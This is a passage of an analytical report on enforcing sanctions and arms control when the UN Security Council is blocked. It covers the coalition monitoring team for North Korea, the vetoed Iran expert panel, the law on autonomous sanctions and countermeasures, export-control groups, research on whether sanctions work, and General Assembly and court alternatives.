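The European Union and members of the coalition imposed new sanctions within six weeks of the report. On 12 October the EU listed three people and four organisations, including Samolet Group, a Russian property developer that it accused of employing North Koreans on building sites in Vladivostok. It also listed a shipping company for carrying Russian fuel to North Korea, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown*. Ten European countries outside the EU, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, promised to align their policies with the decision (The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea*).

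Australia then listed two people and two companies involved in placing IT workers abroad. On 28 October the United States sanctioned ten people and one organisation over similar schemes, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* (2026). In Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026), issued that day, the eleven governments and the EU said that all these measures "build on" the team's reporting.

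The reports may have had less influence than the joint statement implies. The governments that imposed most of the sanctions had supplied much of the information, and they could have acted on it without publishing it. All four of Australia's targets were already under American sanctions, one of them since April 2023, before the team existed (iTnews' *Australia sanctions North Korean IT worker bosses and financiers*). The reports probably help most in persuading other governments to follow, because officials who cannot see American or South Korean intelligence can cite a public document.

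None of this reaches most of the workers. The team estimates that more than 98 per cent of them are in China and Russia, two permanent members of the Council that voted for the ban. Lee (2026), in *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*, noted that the team had called on host countries to send workers home immediately and refuse new work permits. Foreign sanctions can make it riskier for a company like Samolet to hire North Koreans, but only Russia and China can deport the workers they host.

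### The Iran panel that never met

When the UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, so did the mandate for a panel of experts. The Council had created the original panel in 2010 and closed it when the nuclear deal took effect. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members for the new one, but the Council never approved them. Appointments need consensus, so Russia and China could prevent them without casting a veto, as Nichols (2026) explained in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The sanctions committee that would have received the panel's reports also had no chair.

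The United States then proposed extending the panel's mandate for another year. On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted for its draft, Russia and China voted against it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the resolution had no legal basis because the return of the sanctions had been illegal. He added that Russia and China had urged the United States not to force a vote, according to NDTV.

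The veto changed little in practice because a year of quiet obstruction had already kept the panel from starting work. But it ended the possibility that Russia and China might later relent and approve the experts. To create a panel, the Council would now have to adopt a new resolution, which either country could veto.

The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said that Russia and China wanted to stop experts from reporting on Russian and Chinese dealings with Iran, and complained of delayed or refused appointments to the panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic. Her accusation about motive is plausible, especially in Russia's case. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, later alleged that Iran had exported arms to Russia and that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. A UN panel could have tested those claims, but without one, other governments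 have to weigh the word of the United States against that of Russia.

### The American plan for a replacement

On 1 October Waltz told the General Assembly that the United States would promote an "independent, multilateral panel" to monitor the Iran sanctions, The National reported. He said other countries could join but did not explain how the panel would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. France had already said it would study how to enforce the sanctions. One possibility was a team modelled on the one monitoring sanctions on North Korea, with France, Germany, Britain and the United States among its members.

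The panel does not appear to have existed by mid-November 2026. The G7 countries, which include all four of those possible members, promised on 11 November to carry out the restored sanctions in full. Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026), a Russian state outlet's account of their statement, mentions no monitoring team. The delay does not mean that the plan has failed, because the North Korea team also took more than six months to set up after Russia's veto and published its first report fourteen months after the veto. On the same schedule, a team for Iran would start work in spring 2027 and report towards the end of that year.

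A team monitoring sanctions on Iran would have a harder task than the one for North Korea. Russia and China accept that the Council lawfully imposed the North Korean sanctions, but they deny that the Iranian ones are in force, so they would reject the team's findings regardless of the evidence. The United States has also been at war with Iran, so few governments outside the coalition would regard a panel it organised as independent, even if the panel's reports were accurate.

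### What a coalition can and cannot replace

| | UN panel of experts | Coalition team for North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end it | One permanent member, at each renewal | Only the governments taking part |
| Information | Replies from states, visits by invitation, open sources | Members' own information and open sources |
| Access to a suspect's territory | Only with consent | Only with consent |
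| Coverage | All the sanctions, usually twice a year | One subject at a time, three reports in two years |
| Legal standing | Reports to a Council committee that can blacklist firms for all UN members | None at the UN; each government acts under its own law |

A coalition loses only some access, because the UN experts could not enter North Korea or search a Chinese factory either. They could, however, approach any government in the Council's name, and a request from eleven Western-aligned states is easier to ignore. But the coalition can publish an accusation against Russia without negotiating the wording with a Russian colleague.

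The UN panel was also not fully independent. Its experts served in a personal capacity, but governments nominated them and pressed them over their findings. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of making the panel remove evidence of Russian violations from a report, and then blocked the altered version. Still, a finding that survived this process was hard to dismiss as one side's propaganda. The coalition's choice of subjects is also questionable, because its members decide what to investigate and have little reason to look for embarrassing failures by their own companies.

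North Korea rejects the MSMT as a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026)) and argues that its own labour agreements with other countries are lawful and no business of third parties. This argument is legally wrong because obligations under the UN Charter override those under other treaties. A later North Korean statement made a stronger point, that the United States and its partners lack the "means and ability to prove the effectiveness of their sanctions" (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)). This is true, given how wide the estimates for overseas workers are.

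Russia could also repeat an argument that Moscow has used since the 1980s, that only the Council may authorise investigations in its field. This argument is weaker against a coalition than against a UN body or the OPCW. The MSMT does not claim to act for the Council, and no rule stops governments from publishing what they know about other states' breaches. But this independence from the Council also means that no state has to cooperate with the team or act on its findings.

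The eleven governments do not regard the team as a full substitute for the UN panel. In the FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, issued with the labour report, they urged the Council to restore the panel with the same strength and structure as before, although Russia can also veto its restoration.

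## Sanctions and export controls imposed by coalitions of states

Governments can punish a violator without the Security Council by closing their own banks and markets to it. Lawyers call these measures autonomous sanctions. They bind only people and companies under the authority of the governments that impose them, so the harm they do depends on what the violator needs from those countries.

### How the measures work

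The simplest measure is an asset freeze, which forbids banks and companies from releasing the property of a listed person or organisation. The owner still owns the property but cannot use it. Governments usually add a travel ban. These listings worry people who keep their savings abroad, but they may hardly affect an air force commander who never leaves his country.

A trade ban stops companies from selling certain goods to the target or buying from it. The target then looks for other trading partners, often accepting worse prices. A ban does the most damage when few countries make what the target needs.

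Denying banking access reaches further, because companies around the world settle much of their trade in US dollars. When an Indian refinery pays a foreign oil company in dollars, their banks normally pass the payment through accounts at banks in New York. The United States can order the New York banks to refuse payments connected with a violator. It can also order them to close the account of any foreign bank that handles such payments, and a bank without dollar accounts loses much of its international business.

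Secondary sanctions threaten companies in third countries that do business with the sanctioned state. Under an American law of December 2011, a foreign bank that handled payments for Iranian oil risked losing its accounts in the United States unless the bank's home country had significantly cut its purchases. The EU also banned imports of Iranian oil. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than 1 million in 2013. The Security Council had never banned those purchases, and Russia and China would probably have vetoed a ban.

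*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the best-known statistical study of the subject, had earlier concluded that American attempts to force allies to comply with third-party sanctions had "never been effective". The 2012 episode only partly contradicts this finding, because the Europeans cooperated willingly. A better test came in 2018, when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and the EU forbade its companies to obey the new American sanctions. Large European companies left Iran anyway, because the American market mattered more to them.

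A government that controls a scarce input has similar power. It can require a licence for each sale, attach conditions to the licence, and extend the requirement to foreign products made with its technology, as the United States does for advanced chips.

These powers weaken when a target's partners can do without the currency or the input. Small Chinese refineries and banks with little dollar business have kept buying and paying for Iranian oil. Iran also uses digital currencies. On the day in September 2026 that Russia and China vetoed the Iran expert panel, the United States sanctioned two companies, including BitBank, which it accused of connecting Iranian organisations to the international financial system, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

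### When a state may act on its own judgement

Many autonomous sanctions need no special legal justification because they break no obligation towards the target. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, calls such unfriendly acts "retorsion" in *Countermeasures*, a chapter of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. It gives embargoes and the end of voluntary aid as examples, and says a state may take such measures for any reason. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice likewise declined to treat the American trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervention.

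A state needs a justification when the measure would otherwise violate an obligation to the target, such as one in a trade or aviation treaty. It can then rely on the law of countermeasures, subject to the conditions in Articles 49 to 53. The target must actually have committed a breach, and the injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Its purpose must be to bring the target back into compliance rather than to punish it, and it must end once the target complies. If the dispute goes to a court that can make binding decisions and the breach has stopped, the injured state must suspend its countermeasures.

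A state that takes countermeasures after misjudging the facts is itself responsible for a breach. Sur contrasts a state that judges a violation alone, and reacts to defend its own interests, with a common procedure whose judgement binds every party. Findings by the OPCW or the IAEA fall between the two. They do not authorise countermeasures, but a government that acts on them is much less likely to have the facts wrong.

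Identifying the injured state is harder when a government attacks its own people. Iran was plainly the injured state when Iraq gassed Iranian troops. When the Syrian government gassed Syrians, it broke a duty owed to every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no other state suffered the attack. Article 54 allows the other parties to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether these include countermeasures. In 2000 the Commission had provisionally accepted that such states could take countermeasures, but it retreated after several influential governments objected.

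The *Countermeasures* commentary lists cases in which states acted anyway. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States and other Western countries suspended the landing rights of Polish and Soviet airlines, ignoring the procedures in their aviation treaties. In 1998, during the Kosovo crisis, Britain planned to give Yugoslavia the twelve months' notice their treaty required before stopping flights, but then stopped them at once, arguing that President Milošević had forfeited the right to notice on "moral and political grounds". The Commission found such practice too sparse, and confined to too few states, to establish a right. Western governments have done the same more often since 2001, and some lawyers now think the right exists. But the practice is still mainly Western and many other states protest against it, so it is a weak basis for a general rule.

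Secondary sanctions have a further legal problem, because a state may direct countermeasures only at the state responsible for the breach. Iran's violations therefore cannot excuse an American breach of a treaty with China. The United States has to show that closing a Chinese bank's account breaks no obligation to China, or that China has breached an obligation of its own.

### The objection to unilateral coercive measures

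China and Russia call autonomous sanctions "unilateral coercive measures". In a June 2016 joint declaration on international law, they said that adding sanctions to the Security Council's could defeat the purpose of the Council's measures. Most developing countries share at least part of this objection. The General Assembly regularly adopts resolutions against unilateral coercive measures with well over a hundred votes in favour, while the United States and EU members vote against.

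The UN Charter does not support the broadest version of the argument, that only the Council may coerce a state economically. Article 41 lets the Council order all members to stop trading with a state, but the Charter does not oblige members to keep trading until then. China and Russia use economic pressure themselves. China restricted South Korean business after Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, and Russia banned Western food in 2014.

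Two narrower objections are stronger. Secondary sanctions let one country regulate trade between two others, and the EU resents this as much as China does. Additional sanctions can also undo a compromise reached in the Council. Russia and China voted for UN sanctions on Iran in 2010 after negotiating limits on them, and the United States and the EU then imposed far heavier ones. A permanent member that expects this to happen again has less reason to vote for even mild measures.

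### Sanctions on Syria for chemical attacks

In 2013 the Security Council said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if anyone used chemical weapons in Syria. After joint UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks, France, Britain and the United States put a draft resolution to the vote on 28 February 2017. Nine members voted in favour, the minimum needed for adoption, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. Bolivia also voted against it, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained.

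The draft would have frozen the assets of 21 Syrian individuals, companies and organisations, banned supplying them with arms or with materials such as chlorine, and barred the individuals from travelling. It would also have created a sanctions committee and a panel of experts. According to the United Nations' *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft Resolution*, Russia objected that the investigators had relied on "suspicious sources" and that an embargo covering helicopters would hamper Syria's fight against terrorism. China considered the vote premature because investigations and peace talks were still under way.

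Egypt made the best objection, which was that the investigators had not accused any of the people on the list, so members were being asked to punish named individuals on evidence the Council had not examined. Egypt would have preferred to set up a committee first and let it assess each name. The sponsors could have accepted this without giving up much, and might have won a few more votes. The change would probably not have prevented the vetoes, since Russia rejected the findings themselves.

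The American ambassador told the Council that the United States had already sanctioned the people and companies on the list. In January 2017 it had sanctioned 18 senior Syrian officials and five military bodies over chemical weapons. In April, after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, it added 271 employees of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the agency that developed Syria's chemical weapons. The EU sanctioned four senior officers in March 2017 and 16 more scientists and officers in July.

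In January 2018, after Russia had ended the joint investigation, France launched the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons. The roughly forty participating states and the EU promise to preserve and share evidence, and they publish a combined list of people they have sanctioned over chemical attacks. The partnership cannot impose sanctions itself. Russia dismissed it as a closed club that bypassed the OPCW.

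The EU went further that October, adopting sanctions rules that cover chemical weapons anywhere, so it no longer needed a separate legal framework for each country. Its first list, in January 2019, contained the Syrian research centre, five Syrians, and four Russian military intelligence officers blamed for a nerve agent attack in England. All EU governments must agree to each listing, so any one of them can veto it.

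These listings did not stop the attacks. The attack on Khan Shaykhun came less than three months after the American listings of January 2017, and the attack on Douma followed a year later. Few of the chemists and officers are likely to have had much property in the West. The vetoed resolution would have obliged Russia and Iran to stop certain sales, which no Western listing could do.

### Export controls on precursors and nuclear supplies

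Export controls work earlier than sanctions, by making weapons harder to build. In the early 1980s Iraq bought chemicals and equipment for its chemical weapons through ordinary trade, much of it with Western companies. Several governments imposed controls after UN investigators confirmed the chemical attacks on Iran in 1984, but a buyer refused in one country could go to another. Australia therefore invited other exporting countries to a meeting in 1985. The resulting Australia Group now consists of 42 countries and the EU.

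The Australia Group has no treaty and no inspectors. Its members agree by consensus on lists of precursors, equipment and biological materials, and each applies the lists through its own licensing laws. If one member refuses a sale, the others have agreed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Neither Russia nor China belongs to the group. Iran and other developing countries have argued that the group violates Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which protects trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. The members reply that Article I forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, so they have to check what they sell. The Convention imposes both duties but does not say exactly how to balance them.

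Syria's case exposed two gaps in the controls. First, Belgian companies shipped 168 tonnes of isopropanol, a solvent also used to make sarin, to Syria between 2014 and 2016 without the required licences. A Belgian court convicted them in 2019. Second, chlorine has too many lawful users for exporters to restrict it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group plays a similar role for nuclear exports. Governments founded it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its 48 members include Russia and China, so it covers more of the market than the Australia Group, but it decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from its main condition of supply, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. The exemption weakened the claim that the rules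 apply equally to everyone.

### How often sanctions succeed

Hufbauer and his colleagues collected 174 cases of sanctions imposed or threatened between 1914 and 2000. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed to that result. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to at least 9, and about a third of the cases met that threshold.

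The average conceals large differences between cases.

| Kind of case | Share of successes |
|---|---|
| Modest demand, such as freeing a prisoner | 51% |
| All other demands | 30% |
| Target previously on cordial terms with the sanctioning country | 46% |
| Target previously hostile to it | 19% |
| Democratic target | 47% |
| Autocratic target | 28% |
| Financial, export and import sanctions together | 40% |
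| Trade sanctions alone | 25% |

Arms control cases tend to fall in the categories where sanctions succeed less often. A state that secretly builds banned weapons is often an autocracy on bad terms with the West, and giving up the weapons is a large demand. Sanctions against hostile targets achieved some success in nine cases, but in seven of them the sanctioning side also used or threatened force.

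Robert Pape (1997) argued in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* that even a success rate of one third was far too high. He re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the study's previous edition, and accepted a success only if the target made a significant concession after sanctions were threatened or imposed and no other explanation was more credible. In his view, force had decided 18 of the 40, the target had conceded nothing in 8, 6 were trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions cases, and 3 were unclear. That left 5 successes, or about 4 per cent of the 115 cases.

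Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. The earlier edition of Hufbauer's study had counted India's takeover of the princely state of Hyderabad in 1948 as a success for sanctions, although the Indian army had conquered it in four days. Other corrections are more doubtful. Pape attributes the British retreat from Suez in 1956 mainly to a Soviet nuclear threat, whereas many historians emphasise American pressure on the pound. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, defended their study, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

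Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace force, so he gave them no credit where force was the more credible explanation. A government enforcing a treaty usually combines sanctions with inspections, diplomacy and sometimes a military threat, and wants to know whether the sanctions help. Pape's standard is too strict for that purpose, but the original scoring depended too much on the researchers' judgement of what the sanctions had contributed. The patterns in the table are also uncertain, because most of the relationships Drury tested in *Revisiting Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1998) were not significant when he analysed the earlier data with a different statistical method.

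### Deterring a weapons programme before it starts

Both counts leave out governments that never started a weapons programme because they feared sanctions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions have worked best by deterring such governments. In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that cut off aid to countries seeking the technology for nuclear weapons. A government that depended on American trade, aid or troops could then foresee the penalty. Governments with little to lose pursued weapons anyway, and sanctions later failed against them because they had already accepted the penalty.

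Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested the argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. After the laws passed, governments that depended more on the United States were less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries began one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since. His later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, reviewed by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), reports that sanctions against programmes already under way succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases.

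Other developments at the time make it hard to isolate the effect of the American laws. The NPT came into force in 1970, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting nuclear exports a few years later. The Soviet Union was also discouraging its allies from building nuclear weapons. Miller's result holds when he accounts for which countries had joined the treaty, but one reviewer pointed out that the treaty may have changed expectations even among countries that had not joined. The United States also made exceptions, setting aside its concerns about Pakistan's programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 because it needed Pakistan's help.

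The choice of end date can change whether a case counts as a success, as it does for Taiwan. Hufbauer and his colleagues counted American pressure on Taiwan in 1976 as a success because Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Pape counted it as a failure because the work continued. Miller counts Taiwan among the successes. Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, and it closed the programme in 1988 after renewed American pressure.

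In the deterrence model, the American laws made a response to violations more likely and more damaging to the violator, without a Council vote. But they increased the threat mainly for friends of the United States. A state that trades little with the West and has a powerful patron faces a much smaller threat.

### Third states and the case of North Korea

Hufbauer and his colleagues call a country that helps a target withstand sanctions a "black knight". Sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when the target had a black knight, compared with fewer than 6 when it did not. Part of this difference may arise because longer sanctions give a target more time to find a black knight.

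Bryan Early, a political scientist who has studied American sanctions from 1950 to 2000, groups the countries that help a sanctioned state by their motive. Some governments give aid for political reasons, at their own expense. In other countries, companies profit from trade that their competitors have given up. Early found that this trade does much to undermine sanctions, and that American allies are often among the leading offenders. Dubai, for example, was for years one of Iran's main trading centres. A coalition should therefore watch its own members' companies as well as its opponents.

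In 2017 the Security Council banned North Korea's main exports, including coal, seafood and textiles, and limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. The United States added secondary sanctions on foreign banks that did business with North Korea. South Korea's trade promotion agency, KOTRA, estimates North Korea's trade from its trading partners' records. The estimates leave out trade with South Korea and most smuggling.

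| Year | Total trade | Exports |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 2018 | $2.8 billion | $0.24 billion |
| 2021 | $0.7 billion | $0.08 billion |
| 2023 | $2.8 billion | $0.33 billion |

North Korea's exports fell by more than 90 per cent in two years, mostly because China, which bought nearly all of them, enforced much of the ban. Western countries had almost no trade left to cut. The figures for 2021 were even lower because North Korea had closed its borders during the pandemic. By 2023 total trade had returned to its 2018 level, but recorded exports were still only about an eighth of their 2016 level.

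Trade records miss much of North Korea's income. By the coalition monitoring team's estimates, hacking and overseas labour together bring in about $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion a year, close to the $2.6 billion in annual exports that North Korea lost between 2016 and 2018. The comparison is rough, because hackers cannot spend everything they steal and many of the workers were already abroad before 2017. But it suggests that North Korea has replaced a large part of its lost export earnings with income that trade bans do not cover.

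Russia's help has further reduced the pressure on North Korea. In 2024 Russia delivered more than a million barrels of refined oil, over twice the annual limit, according to the monitoring team. Outside estimates of what Russia has paid for shells, missiles and troops range from a few billion dollars to about $20 billion. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018, then grew by 3.1 per cent in 2023 and 3.7 per cent in 2024.

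The sanctions gave the United States something to bargain with. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea offered to dismantle its main nuclear complex if the Council lifted the sanctions that hurt its civilian economy most. The United States rejected the offer because it left other nuclear sites and existing weapons untouched, and the talks collapsed. North Korea has had much less reason to make such an offer since Russia became a major customer.

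### Harm to civilians and the problem of lifting sanctions

The UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s did the most to discredit broad trade sanctions. Living standards collapsed while Saddam Hussein's circle stayed in power. A widely quoted estimate that half a million children died rested on a survey that the Iraqi government appears to have manipulated, and later surveys showed no such rise in child deaths. The embargo still caused severe hardship, and it pushed governments towards measures against named people and particular goods. These measures are easier to defend but usually do less harm to the target's economy, which matters because Hufbauer and his colleagues found that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of national income, about twice as much as failed ones.

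Exemptions for food and medicine do not work if banks refuse to process the payments. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the United States almost $9 billion for handling transactions that involved Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The fee on a shipment of medicine is trivial compared with a penalty of that size, so many banks avoid sanctioned countries altogether, which lawyers call over-compliance. UN aid agencies in North Korea lost their banking channel in 2017 and had trouble paying for operations that the sanctions expressly allowed.

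Banks' caution makes sanctions hard to lift. In 2005 the United States accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere cut their ties with the country. In 2007 the United States agreed to release the money as part of a nuclear deal, but for months no commercial bank would transfer it. It finally went through the US Federal Reserve and Russia's central bank. North Korea did not shut down its reactor until the money was on its way, three months after the agreed date.

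Most large European banks stayed out of Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal because the United States had kept some sanctions and could reimpose the rest. In May 2016 the American secretary of state, John Kerry, met European bankers to reassure them that they could do legitimate business with Iran. HSBC's chief legal officer, who had previously run the US Treasury's sanctions office, said publicly that the bank would not.

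A credible promise of relief can help persuade a government to give up its weapons programmes, as Hufbauer and colleagues say it did with Muammar Gaddafi's Libya in 2003. American sanctions, however, often rest on acts of Congress that a president can suspend but not repeal. President Trump announced in May 2025, after Assad had fled, that he would end the sanctions on Syria, but the harshest of the sanctions laws remained law until Congress repealed it that December. A coalition could make its offer more credible by specifying in advance which restrictions will end at each step, and by giving banks written assurance that they will not face penalties for transactions made while relief is in force.

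## The General Assembly and the courts

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Measures the Assembly supports therefore have a broader political basis than the sanctions of a Western coalition. But on questions of peace and security, the Assembly can only make recommendations, and states are free to ignore them.

### Uniting for Peace

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Security Council could respond only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began to block further action. The United States then proposed a way to take such cases to the UN General Assembly, which adopted *Uniting for peace* (1950) by 52 votes to 5 on 3 November.

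The procedure applies when there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and the Council has failed to act because its permanent members disagree. The Assembly may then recommend "collective measures" such as sanctions. If there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it may also recommend armed force. When the Assembly is not in session, a majority of UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours. Any nine members of the Council (seven in the original text, when the Council was smaller) can also call one, because the vote is procedural and cannot be vetoed. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast for or against.

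In May 1951, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, the Assembly recommended that all states stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. The United States and its allies stopped, but the Soviet Union went on supplying both countries.

The Assembly has also acted after Western vetoes. When Britain and France blocked the Council over their attack on Egypt in 1956, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and set up the first armed UN peacekeeping force, which Egypt agreed to admit. In 1981 the United States, Britain and France vetoed sanctions on South Africa over its occupation of Namibia. The Assembly then urged all states to end their dealings with South Africa, but the three countries, which were among its main trading partners, did not follow the recommendation.

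In a 1962 advisory opinion, *Certain Expenses*, the International Court of Justice held that the Assembly could organise a peacekeeping force with the host state's consent, but that only the Council could order coercive action. An Assembly recommendation for sanctions, unlike a Council decision, cannot override a state's trade treaties. It would mainly help governments that want to impose sanctions but worry about acting without UN support. It would also weaken the complaint that such measures are a Western practice. Lawyers disagree about whether it could make an otherwise unlawful measure lawful.

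The Assembly has met in emergency session under the procedure eleven times, most recently over Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. None of these sessions was about a breach of an arms control treaty. The procedure's wording would allow one, since Council members declared in 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens peace.

### A debate after every veto

Since April 2022, when it adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote, the Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto in the Council. Liechtenstein had been promoting the idea, which gained support after Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine. The resolution also invites the Council to submit a report before the debate and lets the member that cast the veto speak early. The Assembly does not have to decide anything at the end of the debate.

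On 1 October 2026, the General Assembly debated the Russian and Chinese veto of the Iran expert panel. *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that the Chinese diplomat Sun Lei repeated his government's objections to snapback and blamed the United States for attacking Iran during negotiations. But he also said that Iran should "fulfill its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons". The National reported that the Russian ambassador promised to keep opposing the sanctions, while the American ambassador announced the replacement panel during the debate.

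The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, was to send the Council a summary of the discussion. He acknowledged that the veto rule "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

Such a debate puts a member's reasons on record, and other governments can quote them later. China, for example, would find it awkward to defend an Iranian bomb after Sun's statement. But there is little sign that the prospect of a debate prevents vetoes. China and Russia vetoed a draft on the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in the spring of 2026, and The Express Tribune's *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure* describes the Assembly debate that followed. They cast their next veto five months later. The United States, subject to the same rule, has repeatedly vetoed Gaza ceasefire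 resolutions. Members may have held back some vetoes to avoid a debate, but nobody can count those.

The rule also does not cover less visible forms of obstruction. Diplomats said that China and Russia had rejected eight candidates for the Iran panel proposed in April 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). These rejections did not oblige the Assembly to meet, because neither country had cast a veto.

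### The vetoed referral and the Syrian evidence archive

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. Syria had not joined it and Assad refused to accept its jurisdiction, so the court needed a referral from the Council to investigate crimes by Syrian officials in Syria. France proposed a referral in May 2014. Thirteen members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it. Russia argued that prosecutions would get in the way of a peace settlement.

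In December 2016 Liechtenstein and Qatar asked the Assembly to prepare for trials anyway. The Assembly created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), which collects and analyses evidence of serious crimes in Syria and prepares files for any court that has jurisdiction. It cannot charge, arrest or try anyone. The vote was 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, and Human Rights Watch (2016) lists Russia, China, Iran and Syria among the opponents. The Assembly had never created such a body before, according to Just Security's *Russia Maintains Objection to General Assembly’s Mechanism for Syria*.

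Syria objected that Article 12 of the UN Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it. The Assembly's president answered that the UN in practice interprets the article's words "is exercising" as "exercising at this moment", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 37 Texts*. Otherwise, a permanent member could stop the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute just by keeping it on the Council's agenda.

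Two months later, Russia set out a broader objection in its UN mission's *Note verbale dated 8 February 2017* (2017). It argued that analysing evidence and preparing case files are a prosecutor's work, and that the Assembly, which has no power to prosecute, could not give that power to a body it created. Only the Council had ever set up bodies to assist criminal investigations without the consent of the state concerned. Russia concluded that no court could use the evidence, and it refused to cooperate.

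Russia was right that the Assembly had gone further than before. But the IIIM has no compulsory powers, and the courts that receive its files decide for themselves whether to admit the evidence. The Assembly had also created the Secretary-General's Mechanism in 1987, and the Soviet Union had not asked for a vote on it. Some other governments complained about the IIIM's funding. Ecuador said that voluntary funding would undermine its impartiality, and Argentina and Guatemala, which voted in favour, would have preferred to fund it from the UN's regular budget. The Assembly later moved it to that budget.

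Despite Russia's objection, prosecutors and other authorities in 17 jurisdictions had sent the IIIM 544 requests for assistance by the end of January 2026, 107 of them in the latest reporting period (IIIM 2026). The IIIM had supported 257 investigations by December 2025, according to its *Bulletin N° 14* (2025). These numbers cover all serious crimes in Syria, including those by Islamic State, so they do not show how much the archive has helped in cases involving chemical attacks. In September 2026 the IIIM was still discussing closer cooperation with the new Syrian authorities.

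The archive could also be a model for replacing an expert panel that has been vetoed. The Assembly could appoint its own experts to monitor sanctions on North Korea or Iran and fund their work from the UN budget. Russia and China would dispute the experts' mandate, but an Assembly team would be harder to dismiss as partisan than one run by eleven Western-aligned governments.

### Suing the state at the International Court of Justice

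The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears disputes between states, but only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows parties to take a dispute to the court only "by mutual consent", which a government accused of gassing civilians is unlikely to give. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no clause on the court.

Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria at the International Court of Justice under the UN Convention against Torture, which lets one party sue another without further consent if negotiation and arbitration fail. Their application, filed in June 2023, mainly concerned the treatment of prisoners but also described chemical attacks as a way of punishing and intimidating civilians. Syria did not attend the hearing. That November the court voted 13 to 2 to order Syria to prevent torture and preserve evidence. The order did not deal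 separately with chemical weapons.

Assad fell before the court could decide whether Syria had violated the convention. Because the case was against the state, his successors inherited it. They have little reason to defend his conduct, but a ruling could require them to pay compensation for crimes against their own supporters.

Because the case against Syria relies on the Convention against Torture rather than an arms control treaty, the judges can rule only on breaches of that convention. They would have to treat a chlorine attack as torture or a similar form of abuse, and they could not order Syria to declare its stockpile. This approach would be even less useful against a secret weapons programme that had not yet harmed anyone.

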